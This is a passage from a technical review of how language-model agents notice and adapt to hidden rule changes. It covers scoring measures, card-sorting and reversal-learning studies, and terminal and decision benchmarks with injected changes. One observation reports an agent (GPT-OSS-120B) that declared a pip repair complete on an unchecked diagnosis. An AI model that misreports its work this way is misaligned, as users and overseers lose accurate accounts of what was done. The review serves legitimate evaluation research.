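| Perseverative errors | Actions that follow the old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong |
| Adaptation gap | Success rate unchanged − success rate changed |
| Disclosure gain | Success rate disclosed − success rate changed |
| Fraction recovered by disclosure | Disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap |

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of detection. If a run has 10 tasks before the change and 90 after it, an agent that reports a change on every task is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy before and after the change, gives 50% both to that agent and to one that never reports a change. Pinto and colleagues argue that both agents should score zero, as they do on the correct detection rate.

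Average delay is only meaningful alongside the correct detection rate, because it usually leaves out the runs in which the agent never noticed the change. Suppose each run lasts 30 steps after the change, and an agent detects the change after 2 steps in three runs and misses it in seven. Its average delay is 2 steps over the detected runs, but 21.6 if each miss counts as 30. Studies also measure delay differently. A perfect agent has a delay of 0 as Pinto and colleagues define it, but 1 as Gamage and colleagues do, because they include the task on which the agent raises the alarm.

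SAIL-ON reported the share of trials with at least one false alarm, which depends on how long the trials are. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step will raise at least one in about 10% of 10-step trials and 63% of 100-step trials. A rate per step is easier to compare across tests.

A test must let the tester distinguish perseverative errors from other mistakes. If there are only two keys and the correct one changes, every wrong choice is also the old choice, so an agent that picks at random seems to persevere half the time. With four keys, it would pick the old one only a quarter of the time. In open-ended tasks, someone also has to judge whether a new attempt is really new. Singh and colleagues count a "retry" when the agent repeats a failed method or makes a superficial change that keeps the mistaken assumption. They report how many runs contain a retry and how likely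 a retry is to be followed immediately by another. If that probability is a constant 50%, a streak of retries lasts two steps on average.

A single success rate after the change can hide how quickly the agent recovered. Gamage and colleagues therefore report both the average over all tasks after the change and the average over the last few. Suppose two agents fail every task until they adapt and then succeed 80% of the time. If one adapts after 5 of 40 tasks and the other after 25, both average 80% over the last few tasks, but they average 70% and 30% over all 40.

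### A worked example

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of unchanged runs, 55% of changed runs and 80% of runs with the change disclosed. Then:

adaptation gap = 90 − 55 = 35 points

disclosure gain = 80 − 55 = 25 points

fraction recovered = 25 / 35 = 71%

The agent regains 71% of what it lost if it knows about the change in advance. This doesn't show that it overlooked the evidence in the other runs, since it may have read the error message and failed to work out the cause. The agent loses the remaining 10 points even when it knows what changed, perhaps because the new method is harder.

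The gap depends on how good the agent was to begin with. Another agent that falls from 50% to 30% has a gap of 20 points, but it has lost 40% of its successes, about the same as the first agent's 39%. The fraction recovered is undefined if there is no gap, and it exceeds 100% if the agent does better with disclosure than it did on the original task.

SAIL-ON also compared the adaptive agent with its non-adaptive baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 90% before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent scores 55% after it. One measure divides the adaptive agent's score after the change by the baseline's score before it, which gives 55/90, or 0.61. Another divides the adaptive agent's score after the change by the sum of both agents' scores after it, which gives 55/85, or 0.65. On this second measure, 0.5 means that both agents scored the same after the change.

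### How a hasty agent can win

In one possible test, an agent does 40 software installations per run. For each one, it can use a fast server or build the package by hand, which takes much longer. The server works 90% of the time, but in the changed runs this drops to 30% after the 20th installation. Building by hand works 85% of the time throughout.

A hasty agent gives up on the server for good at its first failure. A careful one uses CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier, with a threshold that allows about one false alarm per 1,000 steps. Both build by hand after giving up on the server. Their expected results are approximately as follows:

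| | Hasty agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the second half, unchanged | 85% | 90% |
| Success in the second half, changed | 85% | 70% |
| Adaptation gap | Under 1 point | 20 points |
| Average uses of the server after it gets worse | 0.2 | 5 to 6 |
| Unchanged runs with a false alarm | 99% | 4% |
| Share of packages built by hand in unchanged runs | 75% | 2% |

In 88% of runs, the hasty agent abandons the server before anything changes. It scores much better on success after the change, the adaptation gap and speed of response, but it seems to adapt well only because it has stopped using the server that breaks. The last two rows show the harm this does when nothing is wrong.

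The correct detection rate reveals the problem because it excludes any detection that follows a false alarm, which limits the hasty agent to a score of at most 12%. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* uses the same rule. Singh and colleagues report success rates, which reflect false alarms only indirectly, since an agent that needlessly drops a working method loses points only if it then fails the task, for example by running out of its 32 turns.

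### How many runs are enough

Success rates vary by chance, so small tests can easily mislead. Suppose two agents succeed on 55% and 65% of changed tasks, with 100 independent runs each. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the test were repeated, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.069

or 6.9 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 13.5 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance.

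With about 180 runs per agent, the margin shrinks to 10 points. But the observed difference also varies, so a real difference of 10 points would pass the usual 5% significance test only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the standard formula is

runs per agent = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.10²

which gives about 370. A 20-point difference, between 55% and 75%, needs only about 85. Comparing two adaptation gaps takes more runs, because each gap combines two uncertain rates. If both agents succeed on 90% of unchanged tasks, a test needs about 510 runs per agent in each condition to tell a gap of 35 points from one of 25.

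Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are hard for everyone. If only the first agent solves 15% of the tasks and only the second solves another 5%, the difference is again 10 points, but about 150 shared tasks are enough to detect it. Wang and colleagues use this kind of comparison, matching results on the same 256 episodes with and without a change.

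Repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one. In one of the test sets that Singh and colleagues use, each model attempts 140 tasks five times each, for 700 runs. If the results of any two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those runs measure the average success rate about as precisely as 700 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 233, independent runs would.

The fraction recovered by disclosure is especially uncertain, since it is a ratio of two differences. In the worked example, 100 runs in each condition would give a 95% range of roughly 45% to 98% around the estimate of 71%. With 400 runs in each, the range would still be 58% to 85%. Estimating how often an agent raises false alarms also takes many runs. An agent that raises none in 30 runs where the rule doesn't change could still have a true rate of almost 10% of runs.

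## Tests with card sorting and reversed rewards

Psychologists have used card sorting since the 1940s to see how people cope with a rule that changes without notice. Researchers now give language models the same task, along with reversal learning, another classic test, in which the better of two options becomes the worse. Published assessments of the models' performance range from near-optimal to well below that of healthy adults. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers run and score the tests.

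### A short run of cards

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sees four reference cards, for example one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match each new card to one of them. A hidden rule determines whether colour, shape or number counts. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect". After a fixed number of correct answers in a row, the rule changes silently. A run might go like this:

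| Hidden rule | New card | Player matches by | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Two red crosses | Number | Incorrect |
| Colour | Three green circles | Colour | Correct |
| Colour | Seven more cards | Colour | Correct each time |
| Shape | One yellow circle | Colour | Incorrect |
| Shape | Four red stars | Colour | Incorrect |
| Shape | Two blue triangles | Number | Incorrect |
| Shape | One green cross | Shape | Correct |

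The error on the yellow circle is unavoidable, because the player cannot yet know that colour is no longer the rule. Matching the red stars by colour is perseveration, because the player has just had feedback that colour is wrong. Matching the blue triangles by number is also an error, but it is a sensible guess.

Common scoring rules also count the unavoidable first error after a rule change as perseverative, so even a player who never repeats a rule after learning that it is wrong is scored as making perseverative errors. Suppose there are 64 cards, the rule changes after eight correct answers in a row, and no card matches the same reference card in two ways. A perfect player goes through about six changes and makes one "perseverative" error at each. Two candidate rules then remain, and the player picks the wrong one half the time, which adds about three other errors. Finding the first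 rule adds one more on average. The total is about six perseverative errors and four others.

### High scores and "perseverative" errors

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 120 people a test of the same length, also changing the rule after eight correct answers. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got significantly more cards right than the people, with advantages ranging from 0.4 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 1.2 for o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people.

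People and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer perseverative errors than other errors, while Claude, Gemini and o4-mini did the reverse. Li and colleagues grouped GPT-4o with Claude, Gemini and o4-mini, though its averages for the two kinds of error were almost equal.

The models gave up a failed rule at least as readily as people did, according to a learning model the researchers fitted. One of its parameters measures how far a player's attention moves away from a rule after one error, where 1 means completely. It averaged 0.92 for people, 0.95 for GPT-4o and Claude, and above 0.99 for the other three models. A high share of perseverative errors does not by itself show stubbornness, because even the perfect player above makes more of them than other errors. The study's definition (errors from applying a previously learned rule after a change) does not exclude the unavoidable one. People's larger share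 of other errors probably reflects less efficient searching and more slips.

Results from a second group of people support this reading. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 35, also on 64 cards but with the rule changing after ten correct answers. They did very well, averaging 4.7 of a possible five sets of ten, with 6.9 perseverative errors and 2.8 others. Li and colleagues found the opposite balance of errors in people. This balance is therefore a poor measure of flexibility, because it depends heavily on how efficiently the player searches.

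### Reasoning, pictures and wording

Hao and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models received the cards as pictures or as text, and had to either answer directly or reason step by step first. Each model did ten runs in each of the four conditions. The table gives the average number of sets completed, out of five.

| | Pictures, direct | Text, direct | Pictures, step by step | Text, step by step |
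|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

These models look incapable of the task in the first two columns but as flexible as people in the last. Reasoning made by far the largest difference. It lets a model write down which rule it is testing and what the feedback has ruled out, so it doesn't have to work out both again from a list of past cards. Li and colleagues also showed each model its own earlier reasoning next to the results, which may help explain the high scores in their study.

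Errors in reading the cards explain only part of the gap between pictures and text. Claude identified every feature of every card correctly but completed almost no sets from pictures when it had to answer directly. GPT-4o recognised colours and shapes perfectly but almost always reported six cards when there were five. Both GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes miscounted the symbols, and misreading a card can make a correct rule look wrong.

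The direct condition also shows that a low count of perseverative errors can be misleading. With pictures and no reasoning, Claude averaged 3.1 such errors, less than half the human figure, because it had hardly ever learned a rule to persevere with. With text and no reasoning, it averaged 15.9, with a standard deviation of 17.5, so some runs must have got badly stuck while others did not.

The results also depended on an instruction that the rule would never combine two features. When Hao and colleagues removed it from the best condition, Gemini fell from 4.8 completed sets to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude barely changed (5.0 to 4.7). Without the instruction, more rules are possible, so a single "incorrect" is weaker evidence against any of them. A model that still considers a more complicated rule after that feedback isn't necessarily being rigid.

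An older study had already reported a failure by one of these models. Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, gave four models eight runs of 25 cards each, with a change after six correct answers, and told them to respond only with the number of a card. They calculated that anyone able to switch should get at least 75% right, since each new rule takes at most two wrong guesses before six correct answers:

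6 / (6 + 2) = 75%

GPT-4 got 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 28.5%. In Hao and colleagues' step-by-step text condition, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 84% correct, with about ten errors in 64 cards. The runs also differed in other ways, but it would be odd to call the model flexible or inflexible without mentioning how it had to answer.

Kennedy and Nowak also ran a control in which the rule never changed. Gemini got 98% to 100% right, so it could sort cards, and they attribute its failure on the full test to a lack of flexibility. But scores that high leave almost no room for errors while finding the rule, so Gemini apparently knew the rule from the start. The control therefore tested only sorting, and on the full test Gemini may have had as much trouble discovering rules as abandoning them. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 38% right on the control when matching by shape and 33% when matching by colour, so its 25%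 on the full test is weak evidence that it lacks flexibility.

### Does fame help?

Descriptions of the famous Wisconsin test, including how to do well on it, are easy to find in the kind of text that models learn from. Kennedy and Nowak even named the test in their prompt. A model that recognises it can expect the rules to change without having to discover this during the test.

Hao and colleagues tried to rule this out with a version about alien planetary systems, in which orbits, atmospheres and moons replaced shapes, colours and numbers. The results were much the same, with all three models struggling when they answered directly and doing well when they reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues disguised their test as a game of matching items to treasure chests. These results make it unlikely that the models were reciting remembered answers. However, a model could still recognise the test's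 structure under the new vocabulary, and that may be enough for it to do well.

The instructions often revealed that the rule could change. Li and colleagues told both models and people that "the rule changes periodically" and that errors meant it was time to adjust. Kennedy and Nowak told the models to try a different rule after an incorrect match. The models still had to detect when the rule changed, but they did not have to work out that it could change, which may be the hardest part for an agent that has relied on a pattern for months.

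### Models that could not hold on to a rule

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, using mostly smaller, openly available models. The models had excellent memories and could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people typically manage about seven. They also beat typical human scores on tasks that required remembering words or numbers while checking sentences or sums.

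The models did poorly at card sorting. Each run had 102 cards, none of which matched ambiguously, and the rule changed after every 10 to 15 cards. Across eight models and three styles of instruction, accuracy ranged from 12% to 52%, compared with 77% for healthy adults in an earlier study. Many scores were close to a third, which is what a player would get by picking one of the three rules at random each time.

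The models' main problem was non-perseverative errors, which made up 39% to 81% of answers. Perseverative errors made up at most 10%, slightly less than the 12% for healthy adults. In two models whose results the researchers plotted turn by turn, accuracy rose slightly after a new rule took effect and then dropped sharply, as though the model had found the rule and then abandoned it, which in this test is the equivalent of a false alarm.

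Some models improved when the prompt told them to keep the rule after "correct", change it after "incorrect" and ignore all but the latest feedback. Llama-3.1-70B went from 31% to 50%, and Qwen2-72B from 32% to 48%, or 52% when headings organised the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve by more than a couple of points, with or without the headings. A few lines of ordinary code could carry out this strategy perfectly, so the remaining errors suggest that the models have trouble following a procedure over many turns, not only noticing change.

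Reasoning models made up only part of the difference. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the ordinary one. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, reached 53% at best, compared with 39% for Qwen2-7B, but it is also a newer model, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Many of the reasoning texts did not finish within 30,000 tokens, and some described cards that did not exist. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote that its rule had just been correct, and then wrote, "But maybe the rule changed?" Reasoning clearly helped the same models on a one-step task, naming the middle letter's category while ignoring distracting letters around it. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 47% to 91% on the hard items in that task.

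Reasoning greatly helped GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude in one study but barely helped small models in another. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps only if the model can keep track of the rule, and an 8-billion-parameter model often loses track of it. The prompts and the length of the runs also differed, and nobody has tested both groups of models on the same version of the task.

### Newer models

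NeuroCognition, a set of three psychological tests that Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) present in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, covers ten more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its card test changes the rule after five correct answers. A harder version adds the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule. The score for each completed rule is

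5 / number of cards needed to get five right in a row

and a rule that the player never completes scores zero. A player who makes one error after a change and then five correct answers gets 5/6, or 0.83.

The models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range than on the other two tests. They scored higher with text than with pictures. The human comparison group had only 11 people, who averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their past moves, as the models could. If every card were unambiguous, a player who reacts only to errors would average about 0.79 in the easier version and 0.73 in the harder one. People who could see their past moves did better than that, so some of them may have learned to expect a change after every fifth correct answer. Cards that matched in two ways could also have helped.

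Haznitrama and colleagues also score perseveration more strictly than the other studies. They count a choice only if it follows a rule that feedback since the latest change has already shown to be wrong, so the unavoidable error after a change doesn't count. They separately measure errors made after a player has got three in a row right under the current rule. When the weaker models worked from pictures, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to one they had seen fail. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the feedback seemed to help with the harder pictures, though the gain just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

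### When the rewards are noisy

In card sorting, the feedback is always accurate. If the player is sure of the rule, one "incorrect" proves that the rule has changed, and the player should drop it at once. The test therefore can't penalise an agent that would overreact to noisy feedback.

In reversal learning, the player repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward, say, 75% of the time and the other 25%. At some point the two swap without notice. Behrens and colleagues used a version of this task to study human learning rates. A single loss on the better option is weak evidence of a swap, because that option loses a quarter of the time anyway. Each loss is three times as probable after the swap as before it. By the shortcut used earlier, a player who expects a swap about once in 100 trials should wait for five losses in a row before thinking a swap more likely than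 not.

Switching after every loss works in card sorting but does worse here. If the options never swap, a player who switches after every loss and stays after every win chooses the better option only three quarters of the time and wins 62.5% of trials. A player who always stayed with the better option would win 75%, but that would drop to 25% after a swap.

There is much less evidence on how language models handle reversed rewards than on how they handle card sorting. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed only a weak and variable response when the better option changed after 50 trials.

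Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, report rigid behaviour in three models, but the reward probabilities in their tests never changed. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 repeatedly chose between two planets to find gold, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. In one version, both planets paid off 25% of the time. The models nearly always started with the planet named first. At the least random setting, 90% to 97% of runs stuck to one planet for at least 80% of the trials. This did not lower their expected reward, because the other planet paid off equally often.

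In the other version, one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the same setting, the models chose the better planet in 95% to 98% of trials and switched planets after only 1% to 10% of losses. Gemini 2.5 averaged 74 rewards per run, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. This is close to ideal play when the reward rates stay fixed. Wang and colleagues call it rigid because the models rarely rechecked the other planet, and they leave tests with changing rewards to future work.

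Their fitted learning model gives some reason to expect trouble after a swap. The learning rate in this version was between 0.17 and 0.33, which isn't especially slow: at 0.25, an estimate moves halfway to its new level in two or three trials. But each planet's estimate starts at zero and changes only when the player goes there. If the good planet's payoff fell from 75% to 25%, its estimate would fall but stay above zero, and a player who always chose the planet with the higher estimate would never leave. It is unclear whether the models choose that deterministically, because the fitted values for this reached the upper limit the researchers had set.

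Random output is a poor substitute for deliberate checking. At the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 switched planets after about half of its losses, chose the better planet only 65% of the time and averaged 50 rewards. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. They might behave quite differently if they could write down a plan to recheck, given how much reasoning changed the card-sorting results.

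### From cards to an agent's work

Card-sorting and reversed-reward tasks are cheap to run, and they allow exact comparisons with an ideal player, which is rarely possible in realistic work. They can also reveal a basic weakness, such as failing to keep a confirmed rule for ten cards. There is little reason to trust a model that fails this way with a long job that depends on keeping such a rule, at least with the same prompt and the same way of answering.

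A good score is harder to interpret, because card sorting makes three of the four steps from evidence to a new strategy easy. The evidence arrives at once and is labelled "incorrect". The instructions often list the possible rules, so diagnosis means choosing between two or three of them. The new strategy is then obvious, since a player who knows that shape counts can simply sort by shape. By contrast, an agent whose launch command stops working gets an ambiguous error message, has no list of possible causes and may have to build a new method. It may also have made plans and files that depend on the old method, whereas a card player can abandon a rule without undoing anything.

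There is a little direct evidence that the skill doesn't transfer reliably to other tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues compared models' scores on the harder text version of their card test with their scores on a test of how well models cope when the task changes during a conversation. Across the ten models the correlation was 0.24, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though with so few models even a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The overall score across all three psychological tests correlated strongly (0.86) with general benchmark results, so a good result may partly reflect general ability.

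The models tested are also dated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied most of the human-level results, came out in 2024, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the low scores in these studies don't show what current models can do. The near-perfect scores suggest that the standard card test, given as text and with time to reason, is now so easy that it no longer separates good models. Reversing noisy rewards without warning would be a harder test, particularly with control runs in which the rewards never change.

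## Tests with hidden changes in software and decision tasks

In card sorting, a player can recover from a rule change by picking another rule from a short list. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 provide no such list. The first involves hidden changes in the software an agent works with, and the second involves a hidden decision rule that the agent can learn only through its own experiments.

### Breaking one assumption in a solution that works

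Singh and colleagues made the altered terminal tasks described earlier with an automated method called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). An agent can solve most terminal tasks in several ways, so the instructions alone don't reveal which change would matter. AGNI therefore starts from successful runs and breaks one of the assumptions they relied on. For each assumption, GPT-5.5 works out what an agent would have to notice if the assumption failed, then proposes changes that would break it. It drops near-duplicates and proposals that would be hard to build or unlikely to alter the agent's behaviour. It then edits the environment and writes a new reference solution, with one chance to repair a version that doesn't work. The task then goes through the checks described earlier.

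One of the original tasks requires the agent to create a compressed archive containing exactly two files, app.log and error.log, with no folder names in front of them. The agent then has to extract error.log and compute its checksum, a short code that identifies a file's exact contents. The usual solution relies on tar, the archiving command, storing file names as given. AGNI used TAR_OPTIONS, a setting that tar reads whenever it starts, to make tar put "raw/" in front of every name. The command still produced an archive, but extracting error.log failed with the message "Not found in archive".

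In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini listed the archive's contents and saw the unexpected prefix. In one, the agent suspected an inherited setting, cleared it, rebuilt the archive, checked the names and passed all four tests. In the other, it recognised that the names were wrong but repeated the same command, got the same prefix and stopped, failing three of the four tests.

### How far success fell

Singh and colleagues applied AGNI to three collections of terminal tasks. This produced 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed successfully, first for the original tasks and then for the changed ones.

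| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
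| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. The average drop was about 31 points in the first, 26 in the second and 16 in the third, but relative to the models' original success rates, the drops were 37%, 41% and 29%.

Singh and colleagues deliberately included mild, moderate and severe changes, so these figures don't estimate how often a change in real software would make an agent fail. They judged severity partly by how much GPT-5.4-mini's success fell. The sample may therefore contain more changes that this model handles badly than a random sample would.

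Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the changed ones. In Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points lower than both on the changed ones. The same thing happened in Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also switched order, but only in Endless Terminals, and they were six or seven points apart on both the original and the changed tasks. The margin of error is about eight points with the earlier allowance for repeated attempts at the same task, so this reversal could be due to chance. The first reversal is too large for that, though the choice of tasks may have contributed to it.

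More reasoning before each command helped some models. On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, and its adaptation gap fell from 44.0 points to 32.6. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but it also improved on the original tasks, so its gap narrowed only from 52.8 points to 48.9. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%. At high effort it dropped to 70.8% and had its widest gap, 21.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran with its reasoning switched off, had the smallest adaptation gap of the seven models on these tasks, at 15.1 points.

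### From noticing a change to getting past it

Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on Endless Terminals, averaged over the seven models, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. One might conclude that agents mostly fail because they don't notice the change. The records of the runs suggest a different explanation. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, marked how far each run on the changed tasks got:

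| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was off | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task's tests | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised the change about equally often. Grok-4.20's success rate then fell 25 points between recognition and diagnosis and another 8 between diagnosis and a working revision, while GPT-5.5's fell 3 points over both steps combined. Grok-4.20's rate fell a further 12 points after it got past the obstacle, but it also failed 28% of the original tasks, so many of those later failures may have been unrelated to the change.

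A disclosure includes both the fact that something has changed and a diagnosis of what changed. For an agent like Grok-4.20, the diagnosis was probably more useful. In four runs out of five it had already detected a change, so an alarm that reported only that would have added no information.

After recognising a problem, the weaker models were more likely to repeat a failed approach. Grok-4.20 did this at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one repeat, Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach again at the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. The two models differed much less in how often they gave up too soon. The share of runs that ended right after a failed or incomplete step was 16% for Grok-4.20, 14% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Mistral-Large-3.

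An agent can also end a run because it accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In another task, GPT-OSS-120B had to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, on a machine where AGNI had added a setting that stopped pip from searching for packages. In one run, the agent inspected pip's configuration, removed the setting and installed a package. In another, it blamed the remaining error on an incompatible version of Python and declared the repair complete without checking that explanation.

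For GPT-5.5, revisions led to success 96% of the time when they followed a diagnosis and 68% of the time when they didn't. For Grok-4.20, the rates were 64% and 20%. The diagnosis may not have caused the whole difference, because a simple hidden change is easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, so some of the difference between their results may come from the mode rather than the model. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, including for its own runs. It could credit a diagnosis only if the agent's visible text or commands showed it, which puts agents that write little at a disadvantage. The judge did not affect the last row of the table, which comes from automatic tests.

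### A rule that the agent has to find by experiment

In terminal tasks, evidence of a change usually appears during the work. AdaExploreBench, which Wang and colleagues presented in October 2026, requires the agent to look for it. In one episode the agent is a production supervisor. For each work order, it can keep the current sequence, reorder the work on the same line, authorise overtime or move the order to another line. Every order comes with eight numbers, such as the hours of labour remaining, but only three matter. The hidden rule may add up the three numbers, require all of them to pass a threshold, require any one to pass, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows the four possible forms but not which one applies.

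The episode has 96 orders in 12 batches. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 orders, called probes, and learn how well each of the four actions would have turned out. Probing doesn't lower its score. It then chooses actions for the real batch and receives a payoff for each. The probes and their results stay in its context, but only the payoffs remain from past batches. The agent can therefore infer from a run of bad payoffs that the rule has changed, but not how it changed.

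The main score, *calibrated accuracy*, gives partial credit for a good action that isn't the best. In each case, the worst action counts as 0, the best as 1 and the others in proportion. If p is the agent's average on this scale and b is the average for random choice, then

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Random choice scores 0% on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100%. For one work order, the four actions earned rewards of 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. Rescaled so that the worst action is 0 and the best is 1, these become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0, and random choice averages 0.40. An agent that faced only such orders and always picked the second-best action would score (0.57 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 28%.

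Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 256 episodes with a rule change. They also ran seven of them on matching episodes without a change. The "change identified" measure combines how much of the change the agent described correctly with how much of its description was correct.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Without a change | Probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change identified |
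|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | not run | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

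In the first batch after the change, the six models that had learned at least some of the rule lost an average of 26.9 points. In the last two batches, after at least three batches of feedback under the new rule, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their level before the change.

Wang and colleagues report that models scored an average of 6.2 points higher without the rule change, but this figure leaves out Qwen3.5-9B. The average gain across all seven models is 5.3 points. The weakest models gained almost nothing because they had hardly learned the first rule, so the change did little to lower their scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points. It scored higher than GPT-6 Sol when the rule stayed the same but lower when the rule changed, a reversal similar to those among terminal agents.

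GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, but it averaged 99 probes per episode with a change and 57 without one. The change seems to have harmed it mostly by making it run more experiments, and an agent that had to pay for each experiment would be harmed more.

### Why more probing did not mean better adaptation

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash probed the most and finished third. To test whether agents probed too little, Wang and colleagues required seven models to probe before every batch. The average number of probes per episode rose from 43 to 63, but calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, and by 7.9 points for GPT-6 Sol.

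In another condition, agents could still see the orders in past batches next to their payoffs, so they accumulated evidence without having to design experiments. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents can learn from good evidence but choose uninformative probes. For example, an agent can learn little about any one number from a probe that differs from an earlier one in five numbers at once. However, they did not measure the quality of the probes directly.

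The extra evidence helped agents choose actions much more than it helped them recognise what had changed. The share of the change that GPT-6 Sol identified fell from 48% to 44%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's share stayed at about 44%, even though its accuracy rose by 17 points. Perhaps the visible orders let the agents work out the current rule more closely, or copy the answer from a similar order. Old evidence also did some harm. With past orders in view, Qwen3.8-27B cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode, almost never repeated an old probe, and lost 3.9 points.

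Repeating an old probe is a particularly good way to detect a change here. The payoffs contain no random noise, so if the same order now pays differently, the rule must have changed. One repeated probe per batch, out of the 16 allowed, would catch many changes almost at once. But three of the eight models repeated fewer than one old probe per episode on average, and a fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, repeated about one. A given model tended to identify more of the change in episodes where it repeated more old probes (the within-model correlation was 0.37).

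The agent still has to interpret the result correctly. In the production episode, one of the relevant numbers was the trend in a line's hourly output. At first, a stronger intervention was needed when output was falling, but after the change it was needed when output was rising. GPT-6 Sol then ran the right experiment, using two probes that differed only in this trend. When output was rising instead of falling, the payoff for authorising overtime went up from −0.08 to 0.12, and the payoff for the milder step of reordering the work went down from 0.67 to 0.51. The effect of the trend had visibly reversed. Yet when the next batch included an order on a line with steeply falling output, the agent moved the order to another line, the strongest action and the worst choice. At the end of the episode, it correctly named the number that had become relevant but still gave the old direction for the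 trend.

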